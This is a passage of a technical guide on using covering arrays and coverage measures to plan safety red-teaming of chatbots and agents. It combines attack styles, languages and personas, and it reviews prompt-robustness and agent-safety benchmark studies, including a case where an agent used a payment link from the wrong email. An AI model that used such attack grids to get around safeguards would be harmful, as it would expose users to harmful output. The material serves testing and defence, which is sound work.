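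These figures are far above what good arrays need, because random rows keep repeating combinations that earlier rows have covered. Sarkar and Colbourn lower the bound by stopping the random filling early and adding one row for each combination still missing. In the chatbot grid, 960 random rows would miss about 569 triples on average. Some array of at most 960 + 569 = 1,529 rows therefore covers every triple, and the minimum number of rows lies between 800 and 1,529.

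When attributes have different numbers of values, the effect of adding values on the minimum number of tests depends on which attribute the tester extends. Adding two languages would leave the pairwise minimum at 100 but raise the minimum for triples from 800 to 1,000. Adding two categories would raise the pairwise minimum to 120 and the minimum for triples to 960. Adding a sixth attribute with four values, such as conversation length, would change neither minimum.

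### Building an array row by row

The remainder recipe works for this grid, but a tester who adds a language or a constraint needs a general method. The simplest is *greedy*, which means that it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

1. List all 564 pairs as uncovered.
2. Find the row that contains the most uncovered pairs and add it to the array.
3. Cross its pairs off the list.
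4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

A computer can score all 19,200 rows of this grid at every step. With more attributes that becomes impossible, and finding the best row is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast in all cases. *AETG*, an early generator that Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997) describe in *The AETG System*, therefore looks for a good row instead of the best one. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), even choosing the best row every time would not guarantee the smallest array.

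The *density algorithm*, a related method, does guarantee a maximum size, because each row it adds covers at least as many uncovered combinations as the average row would. However, it can need a lot of memory because it keeps track of every combination. Sarkar and Colbourn give the example of 54 attributes with three values each, which have nearly 19 billion 6-way combinations. The chatbot grid has only 4,072 triples, which fit easily in memory.

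Later rows inevitably add fewer new pairs than earlier ones. There are only 24 persona-format pairs, so at most 24 rows can add ten new pairs each. The first 60 rows can cover at most 484 of the 564 pairs, or 86%, and the last 20 rows of a 100-row array may add only one new pair each. If the budget might run out partway, it helps to start with the rows that add the most new pairs.

### Building an array column by column with IPOG

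*IPOG* is the method behind ACTS, NIST's covering-array program. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, generalised an earlier pairwise method to any strength. It starts with a complete array for a few attributes and adds the others one at a time. Tsuchiya (2019), in *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing*, sets out the steps:

1. Sort the attributes from most values to fewest.
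2. Write a row for every combination of the first *t* attributes.
3. Take the next attribute and list the t-way combinations that include it.
4. *Horizontal growth:* give each existing row a value for the new attribute, choosing the one that covers the most combinations still on the list.
5. *Vertical growth:* put each remaining combination into a row that has suitable blanks, or add a new row for it and leave the other cells blank.
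6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other attribute. Any cells that are still blank at the end can take any permitted value.

The lecture slides *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* include a small example in which attributes A and B have two values each and C has three.

| Row | A | B | C | How the row arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | Starting row, extended with C1 |
| 2 | A1 | B2 | C2 | Starting row, extended with C2 |
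| 3 | A2 | B1 | C3 | Starting row, extended with C3 |
| 4 | A2 | B2 | C1 | Starting row, extended with C1 |
| 5 | A2 | B1 | C2 | Added by vertical growth |
| 6 | A1 | B2 | C3 | Added by vertical growth |

Four rows cover every pair of A and B values. Adding C creates 12 new pairs, and horizontal growth covers eight of them. Two new rows cover the other four: A1 with C3, A2 with C2, B1 with C2, and B2 with C3.

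To cover every pair in the chatbot grid, IPOG would start with the 100 combinations of category and style. Adding language would then create 160 new pairs to cover, followed by 168 for persona and 136 for format. At strength 3, the starting array would have 800 rows, one for each combination of category, style and language. The choices made during horizontal growth affect whether vertical growth has to add rows, so the final array can be larger than the minimum.

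ACTS has several versions of IPOG. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) compared them on control programs. IPOG-F produced smaller arrays on average than plain IPOG, but on three programs it took more than an hour where IPOG took less than two minutes. A five-attribute grid is small enough to try both and keep the smaller array. *Optimal qudit overlapping tomography and optimal measurement order* (2026), a physics paper that uses covering arrays to plan quantum measurements, notes that no tool finds the smallest array every time, even for small problems.

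### Constraints during construction

One of the attack styles spells other scripts in Latin letters. English, Spanish and Swahili already use Latin letters, so the style can't apply to them. Forbidding these three pairs leaves 561 pairs to cover and lowers the minimum number of rows needed to cover all triples from 800 to 770.

The generator has to follow such rules while it builds the array. A finished row is easy to check, but IPOG works with incomplete rows, so it must check whether the blanks can still be filled without breaking a rule. One approach is to work out all the consequences of the rules first. *Avocado* (Richter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes how an open-source testing program does this. In its example, an object can be a square, a triangle or a circle, and three rules forbid black squares, black triangles and black circles. Since every object must have one of these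 shapes, no object can be black, and the program replaces the three rules with one that forbids black. It repeats this kind of deduction until it produces no new rules.

Another approach stores all valid rows in a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed diagram of yes-or-no decisions. Tsuchiya compared two versions of it with three other techniques on 62 problems, and the diagrams were usually faster. Speed matters when there are many attributes and rules, but with five attributes a tester could list all 18,480 valid rows.

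The effect of constraints on the size of the smallest array is harder to predict. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied pairwise arrays for on-off attributes. Without constraints, a formula gives the exact minimum, which is six tests for ten attributes. Once some pairs are forbidden, finding the minimum becomes NP-hard.

Forbidding pairs can also raise or lower the minimum number of tests. In one of Serra and colleagues' examples, five on-off attributes need six tests. Forbidding one pair leaves the number at six, forbidding a second lowers it to five, and forbidding a third raises it to six again. A forbidden pair no longer has to be tested, which can reduce the number of tests, but it also restricts how the remaining pairs can be combined. In their random problems, one to ten forbidden pairs generally raised the minimum, while twenty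 or more sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

Serra and colleagues also developed a faster method that looks for small arrays without guaranteeing the smallest, and compared it with ACTS and five other methods on 300 random problems. Whenever it finished within 30 minutes, its array was at least as small as any of the others. ACTS returned arrays for 76 problems that the researchers' checks had found unsolvable, so it seems wise to recheck every finished row against the constraints. The study covers only on-off attributes, so it doesn't show how many rows a grid with ten categories will need.

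### Required tests and mixed strength

Testers often have prompts that they want to keep, such as ones that broke an earlier version of the chatbot. They can give these prompts to the generator as *seeds*, and it builds the rest of the array around them. Seeds save few rows if they resemble each other. Thirty seeds that all use misspellings cover at most ten category-style pairs, so the array needs at least 90 more rows, or 120 in total. If the 30 seeds all had different category-style pairs, they could fit into an array of 100 rows.

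A finished pairwise array can also seed an array of strength 3, which keeps all of the original rows. If the pairwise array has 100 rows with 100 different category-style-language triples, the strength-3 array needs at least 700 more.

*Mixed strength* means covering some groups of attributes more thoroughly than others. For example, a tester may suspect that certain styles work only in certain languages and with certain personas. An array that covers all pairs plus every style-language-persona triple needs at least 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 rows, compared with at least 800 for full strength 3. Covering every persona-language-format triple instead needs at least 192 rows. Covering every category-style-language triple needs at least 800, so a tester who wants those triples may as well ask for full strength 3 and see how many extra rows it takes.

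In *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Mercan and Yilmaz (2016) let testers write their own list of requirements to cover, such as a triple or the order of two events. Their algorithm takes the requirements one at a time and adds each to the first existing test that can accommodate it, or starts a new test if none can. They acknowledge that specialised generators may produce smaller arrays. Ordering requirements could be useful for testing chatbots, because a covering array of single prompts cannot require one request to come before another.

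### Tools

NIST released version 3.2 of ACTS in September 2019, which is still the version in Serra and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Anyone can download a basic version from NIST's *Downloadable tools* page. The advanced version, which supports constraints, is free on request by email, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance ACTS*. The same page links to CAgen, a browser-based generator from the Austrian institute SBA Research.

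*PICT*, from Microsoft, is a free command-line program. It reads a text file such as this one for the chatbot grid, where short codes stand for the values not yet named:

```
Category: c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, c6, c7, c8, c9, c10
Style:    plain, misspelled, latin, s4, s5, s6, s7, s8, s9, s10
Language: English, Spanish, Swahili, l4, l5, l6, l7, l8
Persona:  none, nurse, student, p4, p5, p6
Format:   paragraph, list, JSON, f4

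IF [Style] = "latin" THEN [Language] <> "English"
  AND [Language] <> "Spanish" AND [Language] <> "Swahili";
```

PICT covers pairs by default. The option `/o:3` changes the strength to 3, and `/e:filename` adds seeds from a file. According to the documentation of CoverTable, a similar tool, PICT silently removes seeds that violate a constraint. A tester who seeds the array with an old failure should therefore check that it is still there.

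### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the company can afford 800 runs, where a run means sending one prompt once and judging the answer. It could use them in three ways:

- *Repeated runs:* a pairwise array of 100 rows, with one prompt per row and eight runs of each prompt.
- *More values:* split each category in two, which makes 20 categories and a pairwise array of 200 rows, with four runs of each prompt.
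- *Higher strength:* an array of strength 3 with 800 rows and one run of each prompt.

The following table shows the chance that at least one run exposes a failure, assuming that all three arrays reach their minimum size, that runs are independent, and that a prompt for an unsplit category is equally likely to fall into either half.

| What the failure requires | How often it then occurs | Repeated runs | More values | Higher strength |
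|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category and one style | 1 run in 5 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Half of a category and one style | Every run | 50% | 100% | Over 99% |
| One category, one style and one language | Every run | 13% | Up to 25% | 100% |
| One category, one style and one language | 1 run in 5 | 10% | Up to 15% | 20% |

Higher strength works as well as repetition even when a failure depends on only a pair of attribute values, because a strength-3 array contains each category-style pair at least once in each of the eight languages. It also tests each pair with eight different prompts, so it nearly always finds a failure that affects half a category.

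This approach requires writing 800 prompts instead of 100. With one run per row, the tester also cannot tell a prompt that always fails from one that fails occasionally. Repeated runs make more sense when prompts take a lot of work to write or when the company wants a failure rate for each one. Splitting a category is worthwhile when the tester has a specific reason to expect different results from its halves, such as a policy that treats them differently.

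*Covering arrays of higher index* cover every pair several times, often without a proportional increase in rows. In the large arrays that *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) examines, which have up to 2,000 attributes with seven values each, covering every pair ten times as often takes much less than twice the rows. The chatbot grid can't be repeated this efficiently, because each row contains only one category-style pair, and covering all 100 of them eight times takes at least 800 rows.

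If the company does not know in advance how many runs it can do, it can proceed in blocks of 100. The first block is the pairwise array from the remainder recipe. For each new block, the tester keeps the categories and styles but replaces each language, persona and format with the next value in its list, going from the last value back to the first. Each block still covers all 564 pairs, so the company can stop after any block, and each adds 100 new category-style-language triples. After eight blocks, every category-style pair has appeared with every language, every persona and every format, for a total of 1,800 triples. If there are constraints, changing the values may produce forbidden rows that the tester has to replace.

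## Measuring the combinations an existing prompt set covers

Many testers already have a set of prompts from old incidents, a public benchmark or users' conversations. They can keep it instead of replacing it with a new array. Kuhn and colleagues suggest measuring which combinations the existing tests contain and adding tests for the missing ones.

To measure which combinations an existing prompt set covers, the tester labels every prompt with a value for each attribute in the input model, so that each prompt becomes a row of attribute values. Some prompts will not fit, for example because they mix two languages or use a style that is not on the list. Leaving those cells blank is safer than guessing, because a wrong label can mark a combination as tested when it isn't.

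### t-way coverage

The *t-way coverage* of a prompt set is the fraction of allowed t-way combinations that appear in at least one of its prompts. A covering array of strength *t* has 100% t-way coverage by definition.

The chatbot grid of ten categories, ten styles, eight languages, six personas and four formats has 564 pairs of values, ignoring constraints. Suppose somebody writes 100 prompts for it, picking each value uniformly at random. A given category-style pair has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in each prompt, so the chance that all 100 prompts miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. On average, the prompts contain about 63 of the 100 category-style pairs. There are only 60 category-persona pairs, so each is more likely to appear, and the expected coverage is 1 − (59/60)¹⁰⁰, or 81%.

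Across all ten pairs of attributes, the 100 random prompts contain about 446 of the 564 value pairs (79%), whereas a pairwise array of the same size contains all of them. Random selection needs 300 prompts to cover an expected 95% of the 100 category-style pairs, and an average of 519 to cover them all. The array has no clear advantage for triples, since the random prompts contain about 21% of them and a 100-row pairwise array contains 19–25%.

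Real prompt sets are rarely this even. Suppose half the prompts use the plain style and 70% are in English, while the other styles and languages share the rest equally. The table shows the expected coverage for 100 prompts in each case.

| Attributes | Pairs of values | Even choice | Skewed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, style | 100 | 63% | 48% |
| Category, language | 80 | 72% | 43% |
| Style, language | 80 | 72% | 37% |
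| Category, persona | 60 | 81% | 81% |
| Style, persona | 60 | 81% | 64% |
| Language, persona | 48 | 88% | 57% |
| Category, format | 40 | 92% | 92% |
| Style, format | 40 | 92% | 78% |
| Language, format | 32 | 96% | 70% |
| Persona, format | 24 | 99% | 99% |
| All | 564 | 79% | 61% |

The skewed set has its worst gaps where two rare values meet. It contains only about 13 of the 63 pairs that combine an unusual style with a language other than English. Each of the 63 pairs appears in one of every 420 prompts on average. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,260 prompts for a 95% chance of including a particular pair, compared with about 240 if all styles and all languages were equally likely to be chosen.

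### Coverage by attribute group

An overall figure can hide a badly covered pair of attributes behind several well-covered ones. Kuhn and colleagues define three measures that look at each group of *t* attributes separately:

- *Simple t-way coverage* is the share of groups in which every allowed combination appears.
- *(p, t)-completeness* is the share of groups in which at least a proportion *p* of the allowed combinations appear.
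- *Minimum coverage* is the coverage of the worst group.

In the table, seven of the ten attribute pairs reach 75% coverage under even choice, but only four do under skewed choice. The (0.75, 2)-completeness therefore falls from 70% to 40%. Minimum coverage also falls, from 63% to 37%.

Simple coverage is a strict measure, since one missing combination disqualifies a group. Kuhn and colleagues give an example of four tests for four on-off switches. The tests contain 19 of the 24 pairs of settings (79%), but only two of the six pairs of switches have all four combinations of settings tested, so simple coverage is 33%.

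These measures come from work on spacecraft software. Engineers had written more than 7,000 tests for each of three systems, based on their judgement of normal operation and possible faults. One system had 82 variables, most of them on-off. Its tests included every combination of values for 82% of the variable pairs, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs. That many randomly chosen tests would almost certainly have covered every combination for every pair. The gaps must therefore come from how the engineers chose values, or from combinations that cannot occur.

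Kuhn and colleagues also calculate the coverage of some common ways of choosing tests. If each attribute has *v* values and the tester varies one attribute at a time from a base row, the tests cover (1 + *t*(*v* − 1)) / *v*ᵗ of the *t*-way combinations. With three values per attribute, they cover 7/27 of the triples and 5/9 of the pairs, which matches the 30 out of 54 pairs in the bread-baking example.

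### Listing and filling the gaps

To find the missing pairs, the tester makes a table for each pair of attributes, with the values of one as rows and the values of the other as columns, and looks for empty cells. A short Python program can do the same:

```python
from itertools import combinations, product

missing = []
for a, b in combinations(values, 2):
    seen = {(p.get(a), p.get(b)) for p in prompts}
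    for pair in product(values[a], values[b]):
        if pair not in seen and allowed(a, b, pair):
            missing.append((a, b, pair))
```

Here `values` lists each attribute's values, `prompts` holds each prompt's labels, and the function `allowed` applies the constraints. NIST's free CCM program does this for higher strengths too. It reads a spreadsheet file with one test per line, accepts constraints, exports the missing combinations and can add tests until coverage reaches a chosen level.

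The tester can also give the existing prompts to an array generator as seeds. Each new prompt can fill only one category-style gap, so the evenly chosen set needs at least 37 more prompts on average, and the skewed set at least 52. If that is too many, the tester has to decide which gaps matter most.

### Comparing two prompt sets

One way to decide is to look at which combinations occur in real use. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing two datasets, called *set-difference coverage*. If Aₜ and Bₜ are the t-way combinations that appear in sets A and B, it is

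|Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|,

the share of A's combinations that do not appear in B. A score of 0 means that B contains every combination in A, and a score of 1 means that the two have none in common.

Suppose a month of users' conversations contains 300 of the grid's 564 pairs, the test set contains 446, and 255 pairs appear in both. Then 45 of the 300 pairs in the conversations are missing from the test set, a set-difference coverage of 15%. In the other direction, 191 of the 446 tested pairs (43%) do not appear in the conversations.

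The first figure gives the tester a short list of gaps that users have already run into. The second is not necessarily a problem, because attackers may use combinations that ordinary users don't. The same calculation works with a public benchmark in place of the conversations if the tester labels both sets the same way.

Set-difference coverage also avoids an objection to ordinary coverage that Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Critics of coverage measures for neural networks had argued that most possible combinations are unnatural, so a high score may mean little. Set-difference coverage compares two sets of real data, so it leaves out combinations that occur in neither. Still, NIST (2021) presented measures of this kind as research tools and left it to later work to establish which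 are useful.

### How the figure can mislead

All these figures depend on the input model. If the tester merges the ten risk categories into five of equal size, there are 50 category-style pairs instead of 100, and the expected coverage of the evenly chosen set rises from 63% to 87%, even though the prompts are the same. Two teams can therefore compare their coverage only if they use the same attributes and values.

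The coverage score measures only the attributes included in the input model. If conversation length is left out, a set of single-message prompts can reach 100% without testing a long conversation, and the list of missing pairs will not show the gap.

A combination also counts as covered after one prompt, even if a filter blocked that prompt or the model would have failed on a second attempt. In the evenly chosen set, only about 26 of the 100 category-style pairs appear more than once. A tester can set a stricter standard by counting a pair only when it appears in, say, at least three prompts. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* page links to newer measures that account for how often combinations occur.

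Cody and colleagues' experiments with images of handwritten digits show how much the frequency of missing pairs can matter. They compared each of two training sets with the same 30,000 test images. The first training set lacked 7.8% of the pairs found in the test images, and the second lacked 7.0%. But 1,337 test images contained a pair missing from the first set, while only 232 contained a pair missing from the second.

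### Does coverage predict how many faults tests find?

The largest test of this question is the 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, which used eight open-source programs. Five were command-line tools in which researchers had planted 715 faults. The other three were BusyBox, Drupal and the Linux kernel, with 197 real faults. Qin and colleagues made four versions of each program's input model, using the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the attributes, giving 32 scenarios.

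For most scenarios, they generated 100 random test suites of every size from 2 to 50 tests, and another 100 of each size with a method that picks each new test to differ as much as possible from the earlier ones. This produced more than 270,000 suites. For each scenario, they used R² to measure how well a suite's coverage predicted the share of faults it found. R² is 0 if a straight line through the data predicts nothing and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

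Three-way coverage had the highest mean R² of any strength, about 0.59. Qin and colleagues explain that two-way coverage soon approaches 100% and stops distinguishing between suites, while at strength 4 and above there are so many combinations that every suite scores low. Simple coverage did worse, with a mean R² of about 0.44. A measure of how evenly each attribute's values occur, ignoring combinations, reached 0.48 for the random suites and 0.41 for the others.

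R² varied widely between scenarios. It was about 0.95 in one scenario for the search tool grep, but 0.04 or less in one for the compression tool gzip. A weighted average of coverage at several strengths had a mean R² of about 0.60, slightly higher than that of three-way coverage alone, but Qin and colleagues recommend using a single strength. Their table for a second measure of correlation can't be used to compare the two approaches, because its figures for the weighted average are the R² figures repeated.

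There are two reasons to discount these correlations. First, the calculations appear to pool suites of all sizes, and a suite of 50 tests will usually cover more combinations and find more faults than a suite of two. The pooled figures therefore do not show whether coverage predicts fault detection among suites of the same size, which is what a tester choosing between two sets of 100 prompts needs to know. Second, each fault in the three large systems corresponds to a known list of combinations, and a test detects the fault if it contains one of them, so some link between coverage and detection is inevitable.

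### Evidence from machine learning

Cody and colleagues trained an image classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region on a map where a second neural network had grouped similar images. They then calculated set-difference coverage for pairs of attribute values in both directions between the upright and rotated sets.

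| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright images' pairs missing from the rotated images | Rotated images' pairs missing from the upright images | Accuracy on rotated images with no new pair | Accuracy on rotated images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
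| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues emphasise that accuracy fell steadily as more of the upright images' pairs went missing from the rotated images, but anything that changes steadily with rotation would show the same pattern. The share of the rotated images' pairs that were new to the classifier seems the more natural warning sign, yet it stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy collapsed.

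The last two columns are better evidence because they compare images at the same angle. The classifier was 12 to 31 percentage points less accurate on images that contained a new pair, so a tester could use new pairs to pick out difficult cases. However, the result depended on the choice of attributes. The map region was the only attribute that reliably changed with rotation, and in early experiments without it, coverage did not correlate with errors.

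Coverage has been less useful on its own for choosing training data. Cody and colleagues tried to adapt the classifier to rotated digits by training it further only on images with new pairs, but its accuracy did not improve. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used coverage to decide which examples people should label in six public datasets. One method scored each example by how many missing combinations it contained and chose those with the highest scores. Another multiplied that score by the current model's uncertainty about the example.

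They then used the chosen examples to train two other kinds of model. Switching models improved performance by at least 5% in eight cases. Compared with random choice, the coverage method did worse in seven of these, while the combined method did better in all eight, by between 0.1% and 6.3%. New combinations seem to have helped mainly when something else indicated that the example was worth learning from.

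### An audit of tool-call safety benchmarks

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for gaps in existing tests without listing combinations at all. They audited three safety benchmarks for *agents*, which are language models that act through tools such as email or payment systems. They chose four environments from each benchmark, such as email or health, and followed these steps for each one:

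1. A language model writes a safety rule for each benchmark case, stating what the agent must or must not do to avoid the unsafe behaviour.
2. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that handles the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates.
3. A language model generates 500 new cases. It first lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then varies the user's role and how much the user leaves to the agent.
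4. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and discard each new case once a judge model marks the agent's behaviour as safe.

The *uncovered rate* is the share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe after the last rule. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, it ranged from 13% to 78% across the 12 environments and averaged 45%. The averages for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were 30% and 19%. All three are old, inexpensive models. The researchers tested GPT-5 in five environments of one benchmark and found rates of 7–13%.

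High t-way coverage and a low uncovered rate are both good signs, but they measure different things. t-way coverage depends only on the prompts and the input model, so it is the same whichever model the tester runs. The uncovered rate also depends on the agent, the judge and the generator of the new cases. In the health environment of Agent-SafetyBench, one of the three benchmarks, the rate was 70% for GPT-4o mini, 18% for Llama and 13% for GPT-5. When the researchers asked a language model for unsafe cases instead of using their two-stage method, the rate for GPT-4o mini fell from 70% to 20%. In the email environment, replacing the judge lowered the rate from 56% to 46%.

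These figures therefore don't measure the proportion of all possible dangers that a benchmark misses. Some of the remaining cases may also have arisen because the agent didn't follow a relevant rule. But the judge marked the agent's behaviour as unsafe in every uncovered case, whereas a pair missing from a prompt set has just not been tested.

Chen and colleagues also made a comparison closer to set-difference coverage. They labelled each case with the mechanism of the failure, the point in the task where it occurred and the scenario. They counted a remaining unsafe case as new if the benchmark had no case with the same mechanism at the same point, or had such cases only in different scenarios. In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases were new. In one of these cases, the user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email, but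 the agent took the link from a different, forwarded email. A tester who finds a case like this can add "a similar item from another source is present" to the input model as an attribute and measure how many existing prompts include it.

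## Writing the prompts and judging the answers

Testers have turned rows such as "houseplants, student, Swahili, JSON" into prompts by filling in templates, swapping words for synonyms, reordering parts of a question and asking language models to write the text. The first three methods are mechanical, so the tester knows exactly what changed, but they suit only simple attributes. A language model can write a request that uses slang and cites an expert, but the request may not match the row.

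### Fixed templates

A prompt template has a slot for each attribute, and each value of that attribute supplies a phrase to fill the slot. In *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine*, Perko, Nica and Wotawa (2024) built a template for asking GPT-4o, now an old model, for a diagnosis. Its slots set how the prompt introduces the symptoms (four values), what kind of diagnosis it requests (six), whether it mentions age and gender (two) and how the answer should be worded (four). These values allow 192 prompts, and 24 of them are enough to cover every pair of values from different slots.

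They tried the 24 prompts on one case, a woman with a breast lump and fluid discharge, and compared the answers with three diagnoses from an online symptom checker. Only one prompt, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, produced all three. The scoring favoured prompts that asked for many diagnoses, because it gave a point for each match and deducted nothing for wrong suggestions. A prompt that asked for a single diagnosis could score at most one out of three if the answer gave only one. Differences between rows therefore partly reflect the scoring rule.

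A template can also name a value without applying it. The winning prompt introduced the symptoms as a "high-level overview" but then described them exactly as the other prompts did, so that value tested the effect of the label rather than the effect of giving the model less detail.

### Swapping words for synonyms

*Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn, Kampel, Leithner and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first published use of covering arrays on language models. Garn and colleagues treated each word of a question as an attribute and its synonyms as the values, and used pairwise arrays to reword yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. If the rewording keeps the meaning, the known answer to the original question is also correct for every variant. They tested two early models, T5 and LLaMA. According to Perko and colleagues, accuracy was about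 the same on the variants as on the original questions.

The same group later released a free tool and a dataset, both called *KomMKonLLM* (2025). For the dataset, the group used pairwise arrays, with at most three versions of each word, to vary 27 questions and tested six models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1. This produced almost 550 prompts, according to the project's final report, netidee's *KomMKonLLM Endbericht* (2025). The group measured *consistency* as the share of variants that got the same answer as the original question.

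Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2025), in *User Guide zu Kombinatorische Methoden für Konsistenz-Tests von Large Language Models*, use the question "can you drink alcohol in public in denmark" as an example. Four of its words have three versions each, and nine prompts are enough to cover every pair of versions of different words. The correct answer is "true".

| "drink" | "alcohol" | "public" | "denmark" | DeepSeek | Llama 3.2 |
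|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drink | alcohol | public | denmark | True | False |
| drink | alcoholic drink | populace | kingdom of denmark | True | True |
| drink | alcoholic beverage | world | danmark | Undefined | True |
| drinking | alcohol | populace | danmark | True | True |
| drinking | alcoholic drink | world | denmark | True | True |
| drinking | alcoholic beverage | public | kingdom of denmark | True | False |
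| booze | alcohol | world | kingdom of denmark | True | True |
| booze | alcoholic drink | public | danmark | True | False |
| booze | alcoholic beverage | populace | denmark | True | True |

Garn and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 is less consistent than DeepSeek. Llama's consistency score is 25%, because its answer to the original matched its answers to two of the eight variants. But Llama answered "false" in exactly the three rows that kept the word "public". A question about drinking "in world in denmark" is no longer clearly about drinking in public, so Llama may have been consistently wrong about one question and right about another.

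DeepSeek's one deviation has a different cause. It correctly answered yes, but in a longer JSON object than the prompt asked for, so the tool recorded the answer as "undefined". Separate verdicts for format and content would have shown that only the format was wrong.

### Changing the order

Some attributes concern order, such as the position of an instruction or the arrangement of options in a multiple-choice question. Ordinary covering arrays don't naturally represent order. A *sequence covering array* of strength *t* is a set of orderings such that, for any *t* items, every possible order of those items appears in at least one ordering, possibly with other items between them.

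Four options A, B, C and D have 24 possible orders. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) use six of them: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. These form a sequence covering array of strength 3, which means that any three options appear in every possible order relative to each other. For example, ignoring D leaves ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all the orders of A, B and C. Six is the smallest number that could work, because there are 24 ordered triples to cover (four choices of three options, with six orders each) and each row covers four.

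Chandrasekaran and colleagues reordered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, each original question and its six variants. The table shows how often the model's choice changed, with subjects sorted by accuracy on the original questions.

| Subject | Questions | Original answered correctly | Choice changed in at least one variant | Choice changed in at least three |
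|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 234 | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 198 | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 324 | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 311 | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 100 | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College computer science | 98 | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 100 | 21% | 98% | 85% |

The model's choice changed more often in subjects where it was less accurate. In algebra it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and random guessing would rarely produce the same option seven times. The order of the options therefore probably mattered most where the model had no firm answer.

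For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran all 23 alternative orders. The six variants had already revealed between 78% and 100% of the questions whose answer changed under at least one of the 23. However, they noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same order. Some changes may therefore be random, and 23 runs give more chances for a random change than six do.

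The six orders also never put option A or D third, or option C second, and the original order ABCD does not fill these gaps. A model biased against the third position could therefore pass every test of a question whose correct answer is A. To test absolute positions, the tester can add an ordinary attribute for the position of the correct answer.

### Having a language model write the prompt

Most safety attributes are too complex for mechanical methods. A list of synonyms can't turn a request for help with fraud into a persuasive message in dialect, so *ASTRAL* used GPT-3.5 for this. The generator may write a good prompt for a different row, for example by dropping the dialect, inventing a persona where the row has "none", or softening the request.

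Softening can be hard to notice. JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a guide on how to "cheat in online exams" and the harmless one asks for a guide on how to "get an edge in online exams". If a generator turned the harmful version into the harmless one, the topic, language and format would still match the row. The chatbot would answer, and a judge that looks only for refusals would record a failure, while a more careful judge would record a pass even though the chatbot never received the harmful request.

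A generator may also refuse to write a prompt. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) report that commercial language models often refused to translate harmful prompts into Yoruba for *TukaBench*, a safety benchmark in seven African languages, so the team used an open model instead. Dropping refused rows would leave the array without the combinations that a safety tester most wants to try.

Other generators change too much. *TukaBench* includes faithful translations of JailbreakBench prompts, and separate versions that add local references such as African places and institutions. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from GPT-4o.

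| Prompts | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Original references | 3% | 9% |
| African references | 23% | 24% |

Suppose a generator told to write prompts in Swahili also made the references local. Compared with the English originals, Swahili would appear to raise the failure rate from 3% to 24%. When both languages use the same kind of references, the difference is six points or one point, depending on which kind. The adapted prompts also tend to contain more detail than the originals, so place names alone may not explain the effect of the references.

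### Checking that prompts match their rows

A check is most useful if the person or program doing it cannot see the row of intended attribute values. The checker reads the prompt and assigns a value to each attribute, and these values are then compared with the intended ones. A checker who already knows that a prompt should contain slang may find some where an ordinary reader would not.

Code can check the length of a prompt and whether it asks for JSON. A classifier can usually identify a major language, but dialect and persuasion may need a human reader. Akinode and colleagues used a program to score the quality of each machine translation. Two translators per language then corrected the errors, using the scores to decide where to concentrate. For the prompts with local references, the lead author also translated the results back into English to check that the changes had survived.

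When a prompt fails the check, the tester can rewrite it or relabel it with its actual values. Either way, the tester should recompute coverage from the actual values. In the nine-row example, suppose the generator writes row 7 in English instead of Swahili. The array loses the pairs of Swahili with houseplants, the student persona and JSON, which no other row contains. The English pairs that replace them are already in other rows, so coverage falls from 54 pairs to 51.

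Small error rates add up in larger arrays. In the chatbot grid of five attributes, suppose the generator gets each attribute right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Then only 77% of rows will have every attribute right. Each of the 100 pairs of risk category and attack style has only one row, and about ten of these pairs will be missing from the row meant to test them. A report of "100% pairwise coverage" would be true only of the planned array.

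### How many times to run each prompt

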